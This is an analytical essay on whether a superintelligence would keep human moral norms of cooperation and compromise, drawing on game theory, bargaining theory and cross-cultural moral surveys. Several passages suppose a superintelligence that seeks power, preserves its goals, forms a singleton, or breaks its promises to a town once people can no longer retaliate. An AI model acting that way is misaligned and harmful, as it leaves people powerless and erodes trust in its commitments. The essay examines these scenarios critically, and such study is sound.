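# Whether a superintelligence would keep or endorse human moral norms of compromise and cooperation

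## The argument and what it claims

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, including planning. How such an agent would treat people is a central question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), and one family of answers starts from human morality. Over thousands of years, people have worked out rules for living alongside others who want different things, such as keeping promises, leaving other people's property alone, and settling for less than everything they want. On this view, these rules are good solutions to a problem that any agent faces when it lives among others, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them. Critics call this idealistic. They argue that the rules worked among people of roughly equal strength who needed one another, whereas a superintelligence might be more powerful than everyone else and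 not need their help.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that people hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The safety of this proposal depends a good deal on whether the AIs would still hold ordinary norms of fair dealing after reflecting.

A moral norm is a shared rule of conduct that people follow, expect others to follow, and blame one another for breaking. Without the blame, it would be only a common habit, and much of the argument depends on whether anyone could make blame have consequences for a superintelligence. Cooperation is joint conduct that leaves each party better off than if each had acted alone, as when two farmers dig one well to share instead of two. A compromise is an arrangement that parties who want different things all accept, though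 none gets everything it wants, as when each farmer wants the well beside his own house and they dig it halfway between.

### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Human morality is largely a system for cooperation and compromise.
2. Long trial has shown that the system works.
3. A superintelligence would face similar problems in its dealings with other agents.
4. A capable agent uses the best available solutions to its problems.
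5. Those solutions would cover the superintelligence's dealings with humans.

If all five premises are true, a superintelligence would deal with humans by norms of compromise and cooperation much like the ones humans already have. Any one of the premises could be false even if the other four are true. If only premise 5 is false, the result could be a society of superintelligences that scrupulously keep their agreements with one another but treat people the way people treat ants.

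Premise 4 relies on the concept of an instrumental reason, which is a reason to do something because it serves a further goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental reasons hold for agents with almost any goal. An agent that wants something in the future is usually more likely to get it if it still exists then and still wants it, so it has reason to preserve itself and its goals. A more intelligent agent is more likely to notice such reasons. The argument from morality adds that nearly every agent would also find the norms of cooperation useful.

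The argument therefore doesn't need to assume that a superintelligence starts out benevolent, which is a large part of its appeal. In the same paper, Bostrom states the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. Philosophers dispute the thesis, but a defender of the five premises can accept it, because even a superintelligence with that goal has to deal with others who want the beach.

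Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, comes close to granting premise 4 while defending a narrower form of the orthogonality thesis. He writes that it would generally be in an agent's interest, whatever its final goals, to gain power, to become more intelligent, and "to be able to cooperate with other agents of similar ability". The restriction to agents "of similar ability" is a serious difficulty for premise 5. Armstrong also counts threatening and cajoling among the skills that go with such cooperation, and people don't usually mean either when they praise compromise.

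The word "available" in premise 4 raises a further difficulty. Human norms are the best solutions that humans found with human means. An agent that could prove its intentions by letting others inspect its workings, or that could overpower the other side, would have options that no human society ever tried. Premise 4 gives it reason to use whichever option best serves its own purposes, which may or may not be the human norm.

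### The problem that the norms are meant to solve

Game theorists usually study cooperation through the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* opens with two bank robbers held in separate cells, each of whom cares far more about personal freedom than about the accomplice. A prosecutor offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences.

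With prizes in place of prison terms, and with "cooperate" for staying silent and "defect" for confessing, a common version has these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and B, reasoning in the same way, defects too. Both get 1 when both could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs that rank the outcomes for each player in this order, from best to worst: defecting while the other cooperates, mutual cooperation, mutual defection,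 and cooperating while the other defects.

A moral norm can make it in each player's interest to cooperate. Suppose the players live among people who blame defectors, and a defector loses 3 points each time through that blame. Cheating a cooperator now earns 2, less than the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against a defector earns −2, less than the 0 from being cheated. Cooperation is now the better move whatever the other player does, and with these payoffs any penalty above 2 would have the same effect. This is roughly how a system of norms could solve a problem that self-interest alone cannot, and it is why, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the philosopher David Gauthier and others have thought that the game reveals something about the nature of morality.

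The penalty solves the dilemma only if someone can impose it and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If A becomes strong enough to win any open conflict, and mutual defection gives it 4 instead of 1, A prefers fighting to the bargain. B still has every reason to want an agreement, but the two no longer share a dilemma, so a norm of cooperation solves no problem for A. Premise 3, that a superintelligence would face similar problems, therefore depends on whether the payoffs for a particular pair of agents still form a shared dilemma.

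### A worked-out version

Hutchins (2024) states the argument fairly completely in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, the middle part of a series on LessWrong, an internet forum about AI and reasoning. The series is named after the theory of morality as cooperation, which says that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation in human social life.

The second essay sets human history mostly aside and tries to show that any group of intelligent agents would arrive at something like morality. Hutchins assumes that the agents interact, can negotiate, and selfishly pursue objectives that may differ. They can cooperate or defect, with payoffs broadly like those of the prisoner's dilemma, and agents who cooperate steadily do better together over time than agents who do not. The gains are money, power, status, computing power and, above all, protection from harm, which are useful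 for almost any objective. Under these conditions, Hutchins argues, the agents "will be forced to derive a protocol for cooperating". Hutchins calls this protocol a moral code. A code forbids some acts and requires others but, unlike a strategy, leaves the next move open, so agents with quite different aims can follow the same one.

Three imaginary agents illustrate the process. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and accepts no limits on how. Another wants profit and trades only by consent. A third wants to preserve biodiversity and refrains from violence. Their aims conflict, and unresolved conflicts could lead to open war, so each is under pressure to adopt a stricter code. Consent to a price does not rule out monopoly or deceptive selling, and the trader may have to give these up as well. The conservationist needs more rules too, because nonviolence still permits theft and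 election hacking. The paperclip maker's code needs the most change. Hutchins applies a test taken from Immanuel Kant, which is to consider what would happen to the group if every agent were free to act in the same way. A code that permits killing and subjugation fails, and the other agents would be justified in eliminating whoever holds it. The paperclip maker can foresee this and amend its code. In the expected outcome, the paperclip maker buys its steel from the trader, and each agent is as free to pursue its own objective as it can be while respecting the same freedom in the others.

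Hutchins expects the resulting code to look familiar: liberty to pursue private aims, bans on harm and theft, honesty in negotiation, enforcement against free riders, and respect for authority within hierarchies. The essay supports premise 2 by treating history as a natural experiment. It argues that groups with better codes cooperated better, and that other groups either lost out to them or copied their ideas.

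A superintelligence might arrive at human norms in two ways. It might adopt them because humans have already tested them, or it might work out similar norms for itself. A defender who relies on the second way can be wrong about much of human history, but has less assurance that the new norms would also cover people, which is what matters most to them.

In the story, the Kantian test explains why the others condemn the paperclip maker, but the paperclip maker changes its conduct because of the prospect of retribution. Without that prospect, nothing in the setup gives a selfish agent a reason to care that its code fails the test.

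No one has established that good moral codes are stable. In *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, Hutchins would like to show that they are stable Nash equilibria, and that step-by-step improvement would lead to one in which humans and AI coexist peacefully. The essay proposes computer simulations in which agents learn by trial and error to pursue their own objectives under codes assigned by the experimenter, who then compares how well the groups do. Such an experiment could reveal which codes help a group to flourish. Because the agents don't choose their codes, it would provide much less evidence about whether a powerful and selfish agent would accept one in the first place. Hutchins does not claim to have solved the problem, and *Morality as Cooperation Part III* lists conditions under which the reasoning breaks down, including a lone agent and a large imbalance of power.

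### One power or several

Premise 3 assumes that a superintelligence would exist alongside other powerful agents, which is an open question. In a multipolar world, there are several powerful agents and none can rule the rest. The alternative is a singleton, which is a single agent, or a fully coordinated group, with no rival able to resist it. Bostrom (2005) introduced the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

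A singleton has no rivals to bargain with, so the prisoner's dilemma gives it no self-interested reason to cooperate. The argument seems much stronger in a multipolar world, where every powerful agent has others to fear and trade with.

The two can overlap. Bostrom imagines a moral code that requires its followers to give each other preferential treatment. Once enough agents accept the code, and can monitor and enforce compliance, holdouts benefit from joining. The code spreads to everyone and, if it is prescriptive enough, coordinates the whole world as a single agency would. This is close to the best case for someone who accepts the five premises. But the code spreads because each new member's good conduct is valuable to the others. An agent too weak to help or hurt anyone offers them little, and whether they admit it depends on the code's rules for such agents.

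### The charge of wishful thinking

People would very much like a mind far stronger than any human to be decent to them, so any argument for that conclusion needs close scrutiny. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* describes a related hope, that superintelligent machines would be clever enough to find the moral high ground and guide people to it, and calls it a "utopian vision". Somebody would have to tell the machines clearly what to look for, and it is uncertain what reaching the moral high ground would mean. The five premises support a weaker claim, that the machines would deal prudently with others. This does not require the machines to be morally wiser than people.

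In its simplest form, the objection is that the argument uses evidence from dealings among rough equals to draw a conclusion about dealings between unequals. *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) illustrates this with an attempt to derive morality from an agreement that even selfish people would sign. Each signer gives up the chance to mistreat others and gains protection from mistreatment, which is a good trade for most people. A king may refuse, because he profits from oppressing many people and almost nobody can oppress him.

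Unlike a king, a superintelligence might not sleep, grow old or need soldiers who obey it. This comparison does not refute the argument, since a superintelligence might have other weaknesses or neighbours as strong as itself, but it means that premises 3 and 5 need defending.

### What it would mean to keep a norm

An agent can keep a norm by complying with it, adopting it or endorsing it. To comply with a norm is to follow it only while doing so benefits the agent. To adopt it is to follow it as a standing policy, without asking each time whether it will benefit. To endorse it is to value it for its own sake after reflection. Armstrong describes mere compliance when he remarks that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose.

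Bostrom describes how an agent might make keeping its commitments one of its final goals, and let others verify that it has done so, because they may refuse a profitable deal with an agent they cannot trust. The agent makes this change for instrumental reasons, but afterwards it keeps its word as an end in itself. If it would still stand by that end on reflection, it has come to endorse the norm. Premises 3 and 4 are only about solving problems, so by themselves they support compliance and perhaps adoption. Endorsement would need a further step like the one Bostrom describes.

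The scope of a norm is the set of beings it protects. An agent can be completely sincere in holding a norm and still give it a narrow scope.

Suppose a new superintelligence depends on the people of a town to run the power station that supplies its computers. It promises them a third of the station's output permanently if they keep the station running while it builds machines to do the work. They agree, and some years later the machines are finished. The townspeople now have nothing left to withhold and no way to retaliate.

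An agent that merely complies will consider what it would now lose by breaking its promise to supply the town with power. The town cannot punish it, but the agent may keep the power on if other powerful agents are watching and would trust a promise-breaker less. In a singleton, where it has no rivals, it will cut the power. An agent that has adopted promise-keeping as a policy does not make this calculation and keeps supplying power. But it adopted the policy for reasons, and it may one day review them and find that keeping promises only to those who can retaliate would serve it just as well and demand less of it. An agent that endorses promise-keeping counts the breach itself as a loss, so the town's weakness gives it no reason to reconsider.

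All of this assumes that promises to humans are binding. An agent could value keeping its promises above everything else, yet hold that promises can be made only to minds like its own. It would then cut off the town and believe it had broken no promise. An agent that cares nothing for promises might still supply the town for centuries, because its rivals punish every broken promise, including those made to humans.

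## Whether human morality is a system for cooperation

Philosophers proposed versions of premise 1 long before anyone tried to test it. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people create property rights and that these rights do not exist outside a state. David Hume, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, agreed that people create property but, as Pomona College's *Political Philosophy* (2018) explains, thought it could exist without political authority. His main illustration was two people in a rowing boat who both want to cross a river.

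The notes for a philosophy course at Pomona College present the rowing example as a game. Each person's best outcome is that both row. The next best is to sit still, whatever the other does, and the worst is to row alone. Unlike a player in the prisoner's dilemma, a rower gains nothing by leaving the other to cooperate alone, so once both are rowing neither has a reason to stop, even without promises or threats of a penalty. Hume thought that people could come to respect one another's possessions in the same way, and in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* he said the same of money and language.

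Hume's example supports the argument from morality, because powerful agents in a multipolar world would have no state above them either. But it applies only while each rower needs the other, and a rower with an outboard motor would not need the other to row.

J. L. Mackie argued that there are no objective moral values and that people invent their moralities. According to Philopedia's *Ethics*, a guide to Mackie's 1977 book, cooperation for mutual advantage is central to his account of why moral systems arise and how people can justify the norms they invent.

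### Curry's seven kinds of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, an Oxford researcher, turned this tradition into a theory that anthropologists could test. His doctoral thesis, *Morality as natural history* (2005), supports Hume with evidence from evolutionary biology and game theory. In *Morality as Cooperation* (2016), he then stated the theory that Hutchins's essays are named after. The theory counts both biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation as part of morality. In one of his examples, a wealthy friend lends you £10 and forgets about it. In another, you spot a £20 note on the ground while walking with someone. Most people feel some pull to repay the loan and to share the find.

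The theory draws on non-zero-sum games, in which one player's gain need not be the other's loss. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) lists seven kinds of cooperation and derives a type of moral rule from each.

| Problem | Cooperative solution | Moral rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives share genes | Help relatives when the benefit to shared genes exceeds the cost | Family values: care for kin, avoid incest |
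| People gain by acting together but are unsure what others will do | Conventions, leaders, badges of membership | Group loyalty: side with the group, adopt its customs |
| Free riders take benefits without paying | Cooperate only with those who cooperate | Reciprocity: return favours, pay debts, avenge injuries |
| Rivals want the same thing and a fight would hurt both | The stronger displays its strength | Bravery |
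| The same | The weaker gives way | Respect for superiors |
| Rivals want something they can divide | Split it | Fairness: share, negotiate, compromise |
| Rivals want something that one already holds | Leave it with the holder | Property: do not steal or trespass |

The biologist W. D. Hamilton published a formula for the rule for relatives in 1964. A gene that makes its bearer help a relative tends to spread when rb > c, where r measures how closely the two are related, b is what the relative gains, and c is what the helper loses. For full siblings r is ½, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. Between a machine and a human r is zero, so kindness between them can't arise this way.

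Respect for superiors can count as cooperation even when the weaker side gets nothing. Suppose two animals want a carcass worth 4 to each, the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −10, and the weaker animal would win one fight in ten. The weaker animal can expect 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 10, or −8.6, from a fight, and gets 0 if it walks away. The stronger animal can expect 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10, or 2.6, from a fight, and gets 4 if its rival leaves. Both do better when the weaker one defers, so deference is cooperative in this theory's sense. Curry and colleagues also observe that one solution to a dispute over a divisible resource is to split it according to bargaining power, which gives equal shares only when the parties have equal power. A superintelligence could therefore follow rules that this theory classes as cooperative and still leave people with very little.

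### The evidence from 60 societies, and then 256

If the theory is right, people everywhere should regard these kinds of conduct as morally good. Curry and colleagues tested this using the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies, which are anthropologists' detailed accounts of particular societies. They sampled 60 societies from six regions of the world. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources.

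Curry and Mullins read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They found relevant material in 1,426 paragraphs, which they passed to a third coder who did not know the hypothesis. Agreement was moderate, with an overall Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three coders then discussed their differences until they agreed on every case.

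Of the 962 observations of moral judgement, 961 were favourable to cooperation. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could win admiration because it showed that the thief was not intimidated. Discussions between coders probably did little to produce this near-unanimity, since the coders had disagreed about whether a paragraph contained approval, but never about whether it contained approval or condemnation. The coding instructions are more worrying because they allowed coders to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made a favourable result easier to get.

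Compromise has the thinnest support, which is awkward for the argument about superintelligence. The researchers put negotiation and compromise under fairness, and found approval of fairness in only 17 paragraphs, from nine societies, compared with 218 paragraphs for property. This is partly because they counted only cases in which people divided something to settle or prevent a conflict. They found ample praise for sharing, but often couldn't tell whether people meant sharing with relatives, friends or anyone. They also suggest that dealings with kin, group members and people of high status were more common, or more valuable, in these societies than dealings with anonymous strangers of equal status. If so, the rules humans have practised most are for dealing with insiders.

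Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by using software to count words. They listed words and phrases for the seven virtues and their opposite vices, such as "split the difference" for fairness and "kept her promise" for reciprocity. They searched for these in 9,653 paragraphs that the archive labels as being about ethics, and compared the results with the earlier hand-coding. The table gives the percentage of societies in which each method found each moral rule.

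| Moral rule | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by word count | All 256, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78 | 88 | 80 |
| Group | 73 | 95 | 90 |
| Reciprocity | 72 | 88 | 74 |
| Bravery (word count includes generosity) | 53 | 92 | 81 |
| Respect | 58 | 92 | 84 |
| Fairness | 15 | 58 | 47 |
| Property | 90 | 85 | 78 |

The software matched the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs. For family values, the coders had found 138 positive paragraphs among 2,436. The software identified 110 of them but wrongly flagged 469 others, so about four in five of its positive results were false. A program that marked every paragraph negative would have matched the coders more often, on 94% of paragraphs. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge the overcounting but argue that it is probably about as large in the new societies as in the old ones, and that the true figures are therefore similar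 too.

Counting words also doesn't distinguish praise from condemnation. A paragraph reporting that people think it wrong to help their families would score as highly as one reporting that they think it right. The larger study is fair evidence that these subjects come up wherever ethnographers write about ethics, but it adds very little to the evidence that people approve of cooperation.

### What universal approval establishes

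The hand-coded study is good evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. The researchers looked for a society that condemns repaying favours or helping relatives and found none. On average, they found 4.4 of the seven rules in each society. Some of the gaps probably reflect thin records, because societies with more paragraphs in the archive also tended to have more of the rules. The researchers could not measure how strongly people held each rule, but their impression was that some societies put family before group and others the reverse.

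A society's approval of a rule also doesn't show whom the rule protects, so a society could pass this test in full and still regularly raid its neighbours. The researchers' codebook describes respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", and it lists going to war for one's group as a way of helping the group. Alfano and colleagues quote a description of Bedouin life in which stealing an enemy's cattle is "an exploit to be proud of".

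The researchers looked for cooperative morals, and finding them everywhere would not show that people have no other kind. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in a comment printed with the 2019 paper that to show morality is cooperation, one must also show that people do not moralize other things. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead with old inventories of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, and questions whether current theories represent the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

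### Purity, sex and sacred cows

The best-known rival to Curry's theory in psychology is moral foundations theory, which proposes five universal concerns. *Decoding morality across cultures* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) lists them as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each with its opposite. The theories disagree mainly about care and purity, which Curry does not accept as separate moral domains. They disagree less about authority, because Curry's theory includes respect for superiors and explains it as a way to avoid fights. Curry and his colleagues also object that the five foundations leave out family, reciprocity, bravery and property.

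Premise 1 could be true whichever side is right. The premise is only that morality is *largely* a system for cooperation, and Alfano and colleagues describe moral foundations theory as holding that morality is mostly about cooperation. Jonathan Haidt, one of the theory's founders, has written that morality works to restrain self-interest and make cooperative societies possible.

Other critics cite moral rules that seem less related to cooperation. Bloom points to rules about sex and the treatment of corpses, and doubts that people outraged by bestiality are upset about bad cooperation. He also thinks that hitting someone without permission is a more basic wrong than failing to respect possessions. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add the Indian prohibition on killing cows and the widespread ban on selling kidneys, which stops trades that both parties want. The philosopher David Wong thinks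 morality also includes ideals of a worthwhile life, which can require more than cooperation does.

Curry and colleagues reply case by case. They suggest that people moralize disgust only when avoidance solves a cooperative problem, as when an unburied corpse threatens the neighbours' health, and not when someone avoids rotten food. Sexual morality may also be a form of cooperation, in which infidelity breaches an exchange and monogamy divides mates equally. Hindus may protect cows because they regard them as family or as a symbol of the group. People condemn battery but approve of self-defence and punishment, so whether harm is wrong seems to depend on whether it damages cooperation.

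The reply about harm is the most persuasive, because it predicts a pattern researchers can check. The reply about cows is weak, because if regarding an animal as one's mother is enough to make a taboo about it count as cooperation, hardly any taboo could count against the theory. The theory is already hard to refute, since revenge and forgiveness both count as reciprocity, and Curry and colleagues explain the Chuuk's admiration for open theft as one cooperative value overriding another.

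Smith and Kurzban also raise the trolley problem, a set of imagined cases in which killing one person would save five. In some versions, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, most people judge the killing wrong even though more people would survive. Curry and colleagues answer that moral strategies work as conditional rules, not calculations of the best total outcome, and sometimes misfire. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to three such dilemmas and found the same broad pattern of preferences everywhere. The preferences differed in strength, which they link to relational mobility, or how freely people can leave old relationships and form new ones. This link would make sense if such judgements partly serve to keep the trust of one's partners, but a correlation between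 countries can't establish that they do.

Smith and Kurzban's last objection is that people interpret fairness to suit themselves. In an experiment they cite, one player did three times as much work as the other and then divided the earnings. The player who had worked more thought a three-to-one split fairer, while the other preferred an equal split. Curry and colleagues accept this and say their theory predicts it, because people offered several cooperative arrangements will favour the one that benefits them most. A superintelligence might likewise sincerely accept fairness as a norm but argue for the version that gives it nearly everything.

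### Those who cannot repay

Many people believe that they owe something to a stray dog, to a stranger they will never meet again, or to people who will be alive in three hundred years. None of them is likely to return a favour, and people not yet born cannot retaliate if we harm them.

In *A Natural History of Human Morality*, Tomasello (2016) distinguishes a morality of sympathy from a morality of fairness. He considers sympathy more basic and thinks it almost certainly grew out of parents' care for their offspring. On this account, a person who feeds a stray acts on a disposition that never depended on repayment.

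Defenders of morality as cooperation can explain kindness to those who can't repay it in two ways. Curry and colleagues note that generosity can serve as a display of status, so this kindness may earn the respect of people who can repay it. It may also be a by-product of dispositions that evolved for helping relatives but that other creatures can trigger. Both explanations are plausible for humans, but neither applies easily to a superintelligence. Displaying generosity is useful only to someone with an audience whose respect is worth having, which a superintelligence might not have. A machine also has no evolutionary history of parental care, although its makers might try to build in something similar.

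### Origin, function and justification

Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, begins by separating the question of how people established the rules of justice from the question of why they regard keeping them as a virtue. The statement that morality is for cooperation runs together at least three claims:

- Origin: moral rules arose because they helped people cooperate.
- Function: helping people cooperate is what the rules do now, and is part of why they last.
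- Justification: the rules are binding because they help people cooperate.

A rule can lose its original function or gain a new one. Perhaps the feeling that the human body is sacred once helped people live together, but it now blocks trades in kidneys that would benefit both sides. A village may keep up an old funeral rite mainly because it brings everyone together, even though the rite began for another reason.

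The function of a moral norm can also differ from its justification. Curry and colleagues suggest that respect for prior possession reduces conflict over mates, and that this could explain why some societies have treated rape as a form of theft. Even if they are right, this would not explain why rape is wrong, because the wrong is done to the person attacked and not to anyone who claims to own her.

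Alfano and colleagues describe Curry's theory as mainly about function, but neither survey measured function directly. The surveys recorded what people approve of or what ethnographers write about, not whether societies with these rules cooperate better because of them. Curry and colleagues list that comparison among the work still to do.

Curry sometimes goes further, as in the online magazine TVOL (2018), where he wrote that morality is "always and everywhere a cooperative phenomenon" and that everyone agrees cooperating is the right thing to do. An agent unlike people could accept that they all agree on this without agreeing itself. Bloom asks why people regard cooperation as a duty when they could simply like it, as most like ice cream. Curry and colleagues answer that some things promote cooperation whether anyone likes it or not, and that other people impose the demands of cooperation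 on us. Both points may be true, but they give an agent a reason to cooperate only if it wants what cooperation brings or others can pressure it.

The argument about superintelligence depends on the claim about function. Under premise 4, a capable agent uses whatever solves its problems, regardless of where the solution came from. The norms' origin matters indirectly, because a history of solving such problems would be evidence for premise 2. The claim about justification isn't needed to show that an agent would comply with the norms or adopt them, but a defender would need it, or something like it, to show that the agent would endorse them.

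Premise 1 is plausible if it says only that human morality is largely a system for cooperation. The argument can grant critics that norms about corpses, cows and sex don't serve cooperation, because it relies only on the part of morality that does. But then it gives a superintelligence a reason to adopt norms about promises, property and fair division, and so far no reason to adopt the concern that people feel for a stray dog. If people one day have nothing to offer a superintelligence, they will need that concern from it more than they need rules of exchange.

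## What makes a compromise acceptable

A norm of compromise requires people to settle for less than everything they want, but it leaves open how much less. The two farmers who share a well might dig it halfway between their houses. But if one of them already has a stream on his land, he can manage without the well and may refuse to help unless they dig it close to his door. Either arrangement would be a compromise. If a superintelligence needs an agreement with people much less than they need one with it, it matters a great deal which kind of compromise they could expect.

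### Products and sums

The mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced such disputes to two elements. One is the set of feasible outcomes, each written as a pair of numbers, called utilities, that measure how much each party values it. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. A party's gain from a deal is its utility under the deal minus its utility at the disagreement point. Nash's solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two gains:

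(A's utility − A's disagreement utility) × (B's utility − B's disagreement utility)

The best-known alternative to Nash's solution is the utilitarian sum, which picks the outcome with the largest total utility. Suppose A and B must choose between (9, 2) and (5, 5), and both get 0 if they fail to agree. The totals are 11 and 10, so the sum picks (9, 2). The products are 18 and 25, so Nash's solution picks (5, 5).

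The sum works only if A's utility and B's utility are on a common scale. If B's utility is measured in units a tenth of the size, the same two outcomes become (9, 20) and (5, 50). The second outcome now has the larger sum, although only the units have changed. Both products increase tenfold, to 180 and 250, so Nash's choice stays the same. This is a practical advantage when one party is a machine, because nobody may know how to compare its satisfaction with a person's. Under the sum, an agent that could claim a large enough scale for its utility would be entitled to nearly everything.

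Nash listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and showed that only the product rule meets them all. The rule must not pick an outcome if another would be better for one party and no worse for the other. It must treat the parties alike and must not depend on the choice of units. Removing an outcome that the rule would not have picked must not change which outcome it picks. Critics reject this last condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, more often than the others.

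### Equal concessions

Gauthier proposed a different rule in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, he expected each bargainer to care most about how much it concedes compared with the others. A party's relative concession is the part of its greatest possible gain that it gives up:

(best possible utility − actual utility) ÷ (best possible utility − disagreement utility)

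Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession picks the outcome whose largest relative concession is as small as possible. With two parties, this usually means that they make equal relative concessions. It then gives the same answer as a rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky derived from different conditions in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975).

Suppose A and B have 100 units of electricity to divide and get none without a deal. A can use all 100, but B can use at most 50. Nash's solution gives them 50 each, so A concedes half of the most it could have had and B concedes nothing. Gauthier's rule gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each concedes a third. If B could use all 100, both rules would give 50 each. The independence condition implies that B's limit shouldn't matter, because it only removes outcomes that Nash's rule would not have picked. Under Gauthier's rule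 the limit does matter, and the party that can use more electricity gets more.

Nash's rule can also disadvantage the party with the weaker appetite in a way that seems worse. Suppose the best deals open to A and B are (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) and mixtures of neighbouring deals in this list. Nash's solution is (75, 75). Then somebody invents a machine that makes (100, 70) possible, along with mixtures of that and (0, 100). Whatever A gets, B could now have at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution moves to (100, 70), so B loses 5. Gauthier's rule gives each of them about 77. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the independence condition with one that rules out this kind of loss. If a superintelligence's inventions kept enlarging what was possible, whether people gained from them could depend on which of these conditions was adopted.

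### Which rule people prefer

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether adding or multiplying each group's benefits better matches people's judgement. They asked US adults recruited online to advise an imaginary health department. Each question described how three proposals would affect three groups of equal size, and participants chose the "best compromise". The proposals shortened waits or journeys, cut the cost of a medical visit, or lengthened lives. In one scenario, a proposal saves one group $1 per visit and the other two groups $101 each, while another saves every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201).

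The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, for which the sum and the product disagree in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers sampled 18 of the 162. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area matched the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volume matched the product, or both charts. Random guessing would have selected each proposal about a third of the time.

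| Answers | Numbers only | With charts |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the product's proposal when the rules disagreed | 116 of 216 | 145 to 165 of 216 |
| Chose the sum's proposal when the rules disagreed | 37 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |
| Chose the proposal that both rules favoured | 56 of 132 | 85 to 100 of 132 |

People preferred the proposal with the highest product in every condition, even when the only chart they saw showed the sum. The result without charts is weaker evidence, because participants who saw only numbers often missed the proposal when it had both the highest product and the highest sum. A sum with a modest penalty for inequality leads to exactly the same choices as the product, so the answers don't show that people multiply. Participants may just have wanted a good total that left no group far behind.

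Moore and colleagues also gave the scenarios to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When the product and sum rules favoured different proposals, it chose the one favoured by the product rule in 60 to 67 of 72 answers and never chose the one favoured by the sum rule. But when both rules favoured the same proposal, it chose that proposal in only 16 to 26 of 40 answers, so it was not consistently applying either rule.

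The experiments left out unequal power. All the groups were the same size and had the same fallback, so no participant had to judge a deal that only one side could easily walk away from.

### Equal gains, unequal shares

Suppose A and B divide 100 units and have linear utility, so each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. Each party's fallback is what it gets at the disagreement point, and the surplus from a deal is 100 minus the two fallbacks. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, which add up to the surplus. The product of two numbers with a fixed total is largest when they are equal, so each party gets its fallback plus half the surplus.

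| A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 90 | 10 |
| 96 | 0 | 4 | 98 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Gauthier's rule gives the same splits. When the fallbacks are 80 and 0, A and B can each gain at most 20, and each concedes 10 of it. The utilitarian sum doesn't help B either, because every way of dividing the 100 units has the same total. With fallbacks of 100 and 0, A and B have nothing to bargain over.

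These could be four stages in one relationship. A might be a superintelligence like the one with the power station, which needs people only until its machines can do their work. At each stage it negotiates honestly, keeps its word until the agreement expires, and takes exactly half the surplus. People's share falls from 50 to nothing, although nobody has broken or changed a norm of compromise. So even a proof that a superintelligence would keep these norms would not show that people would do well under them.

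A small share can be a large amount. If A and B could produce 10,000 units together and A could produce 9,800 alone, B would get 100, which is as much as the two had to divide in the earlier example. But B gets this only because its help adds 200 units. If A could produce all 10,000 alone, B would again get nothing.

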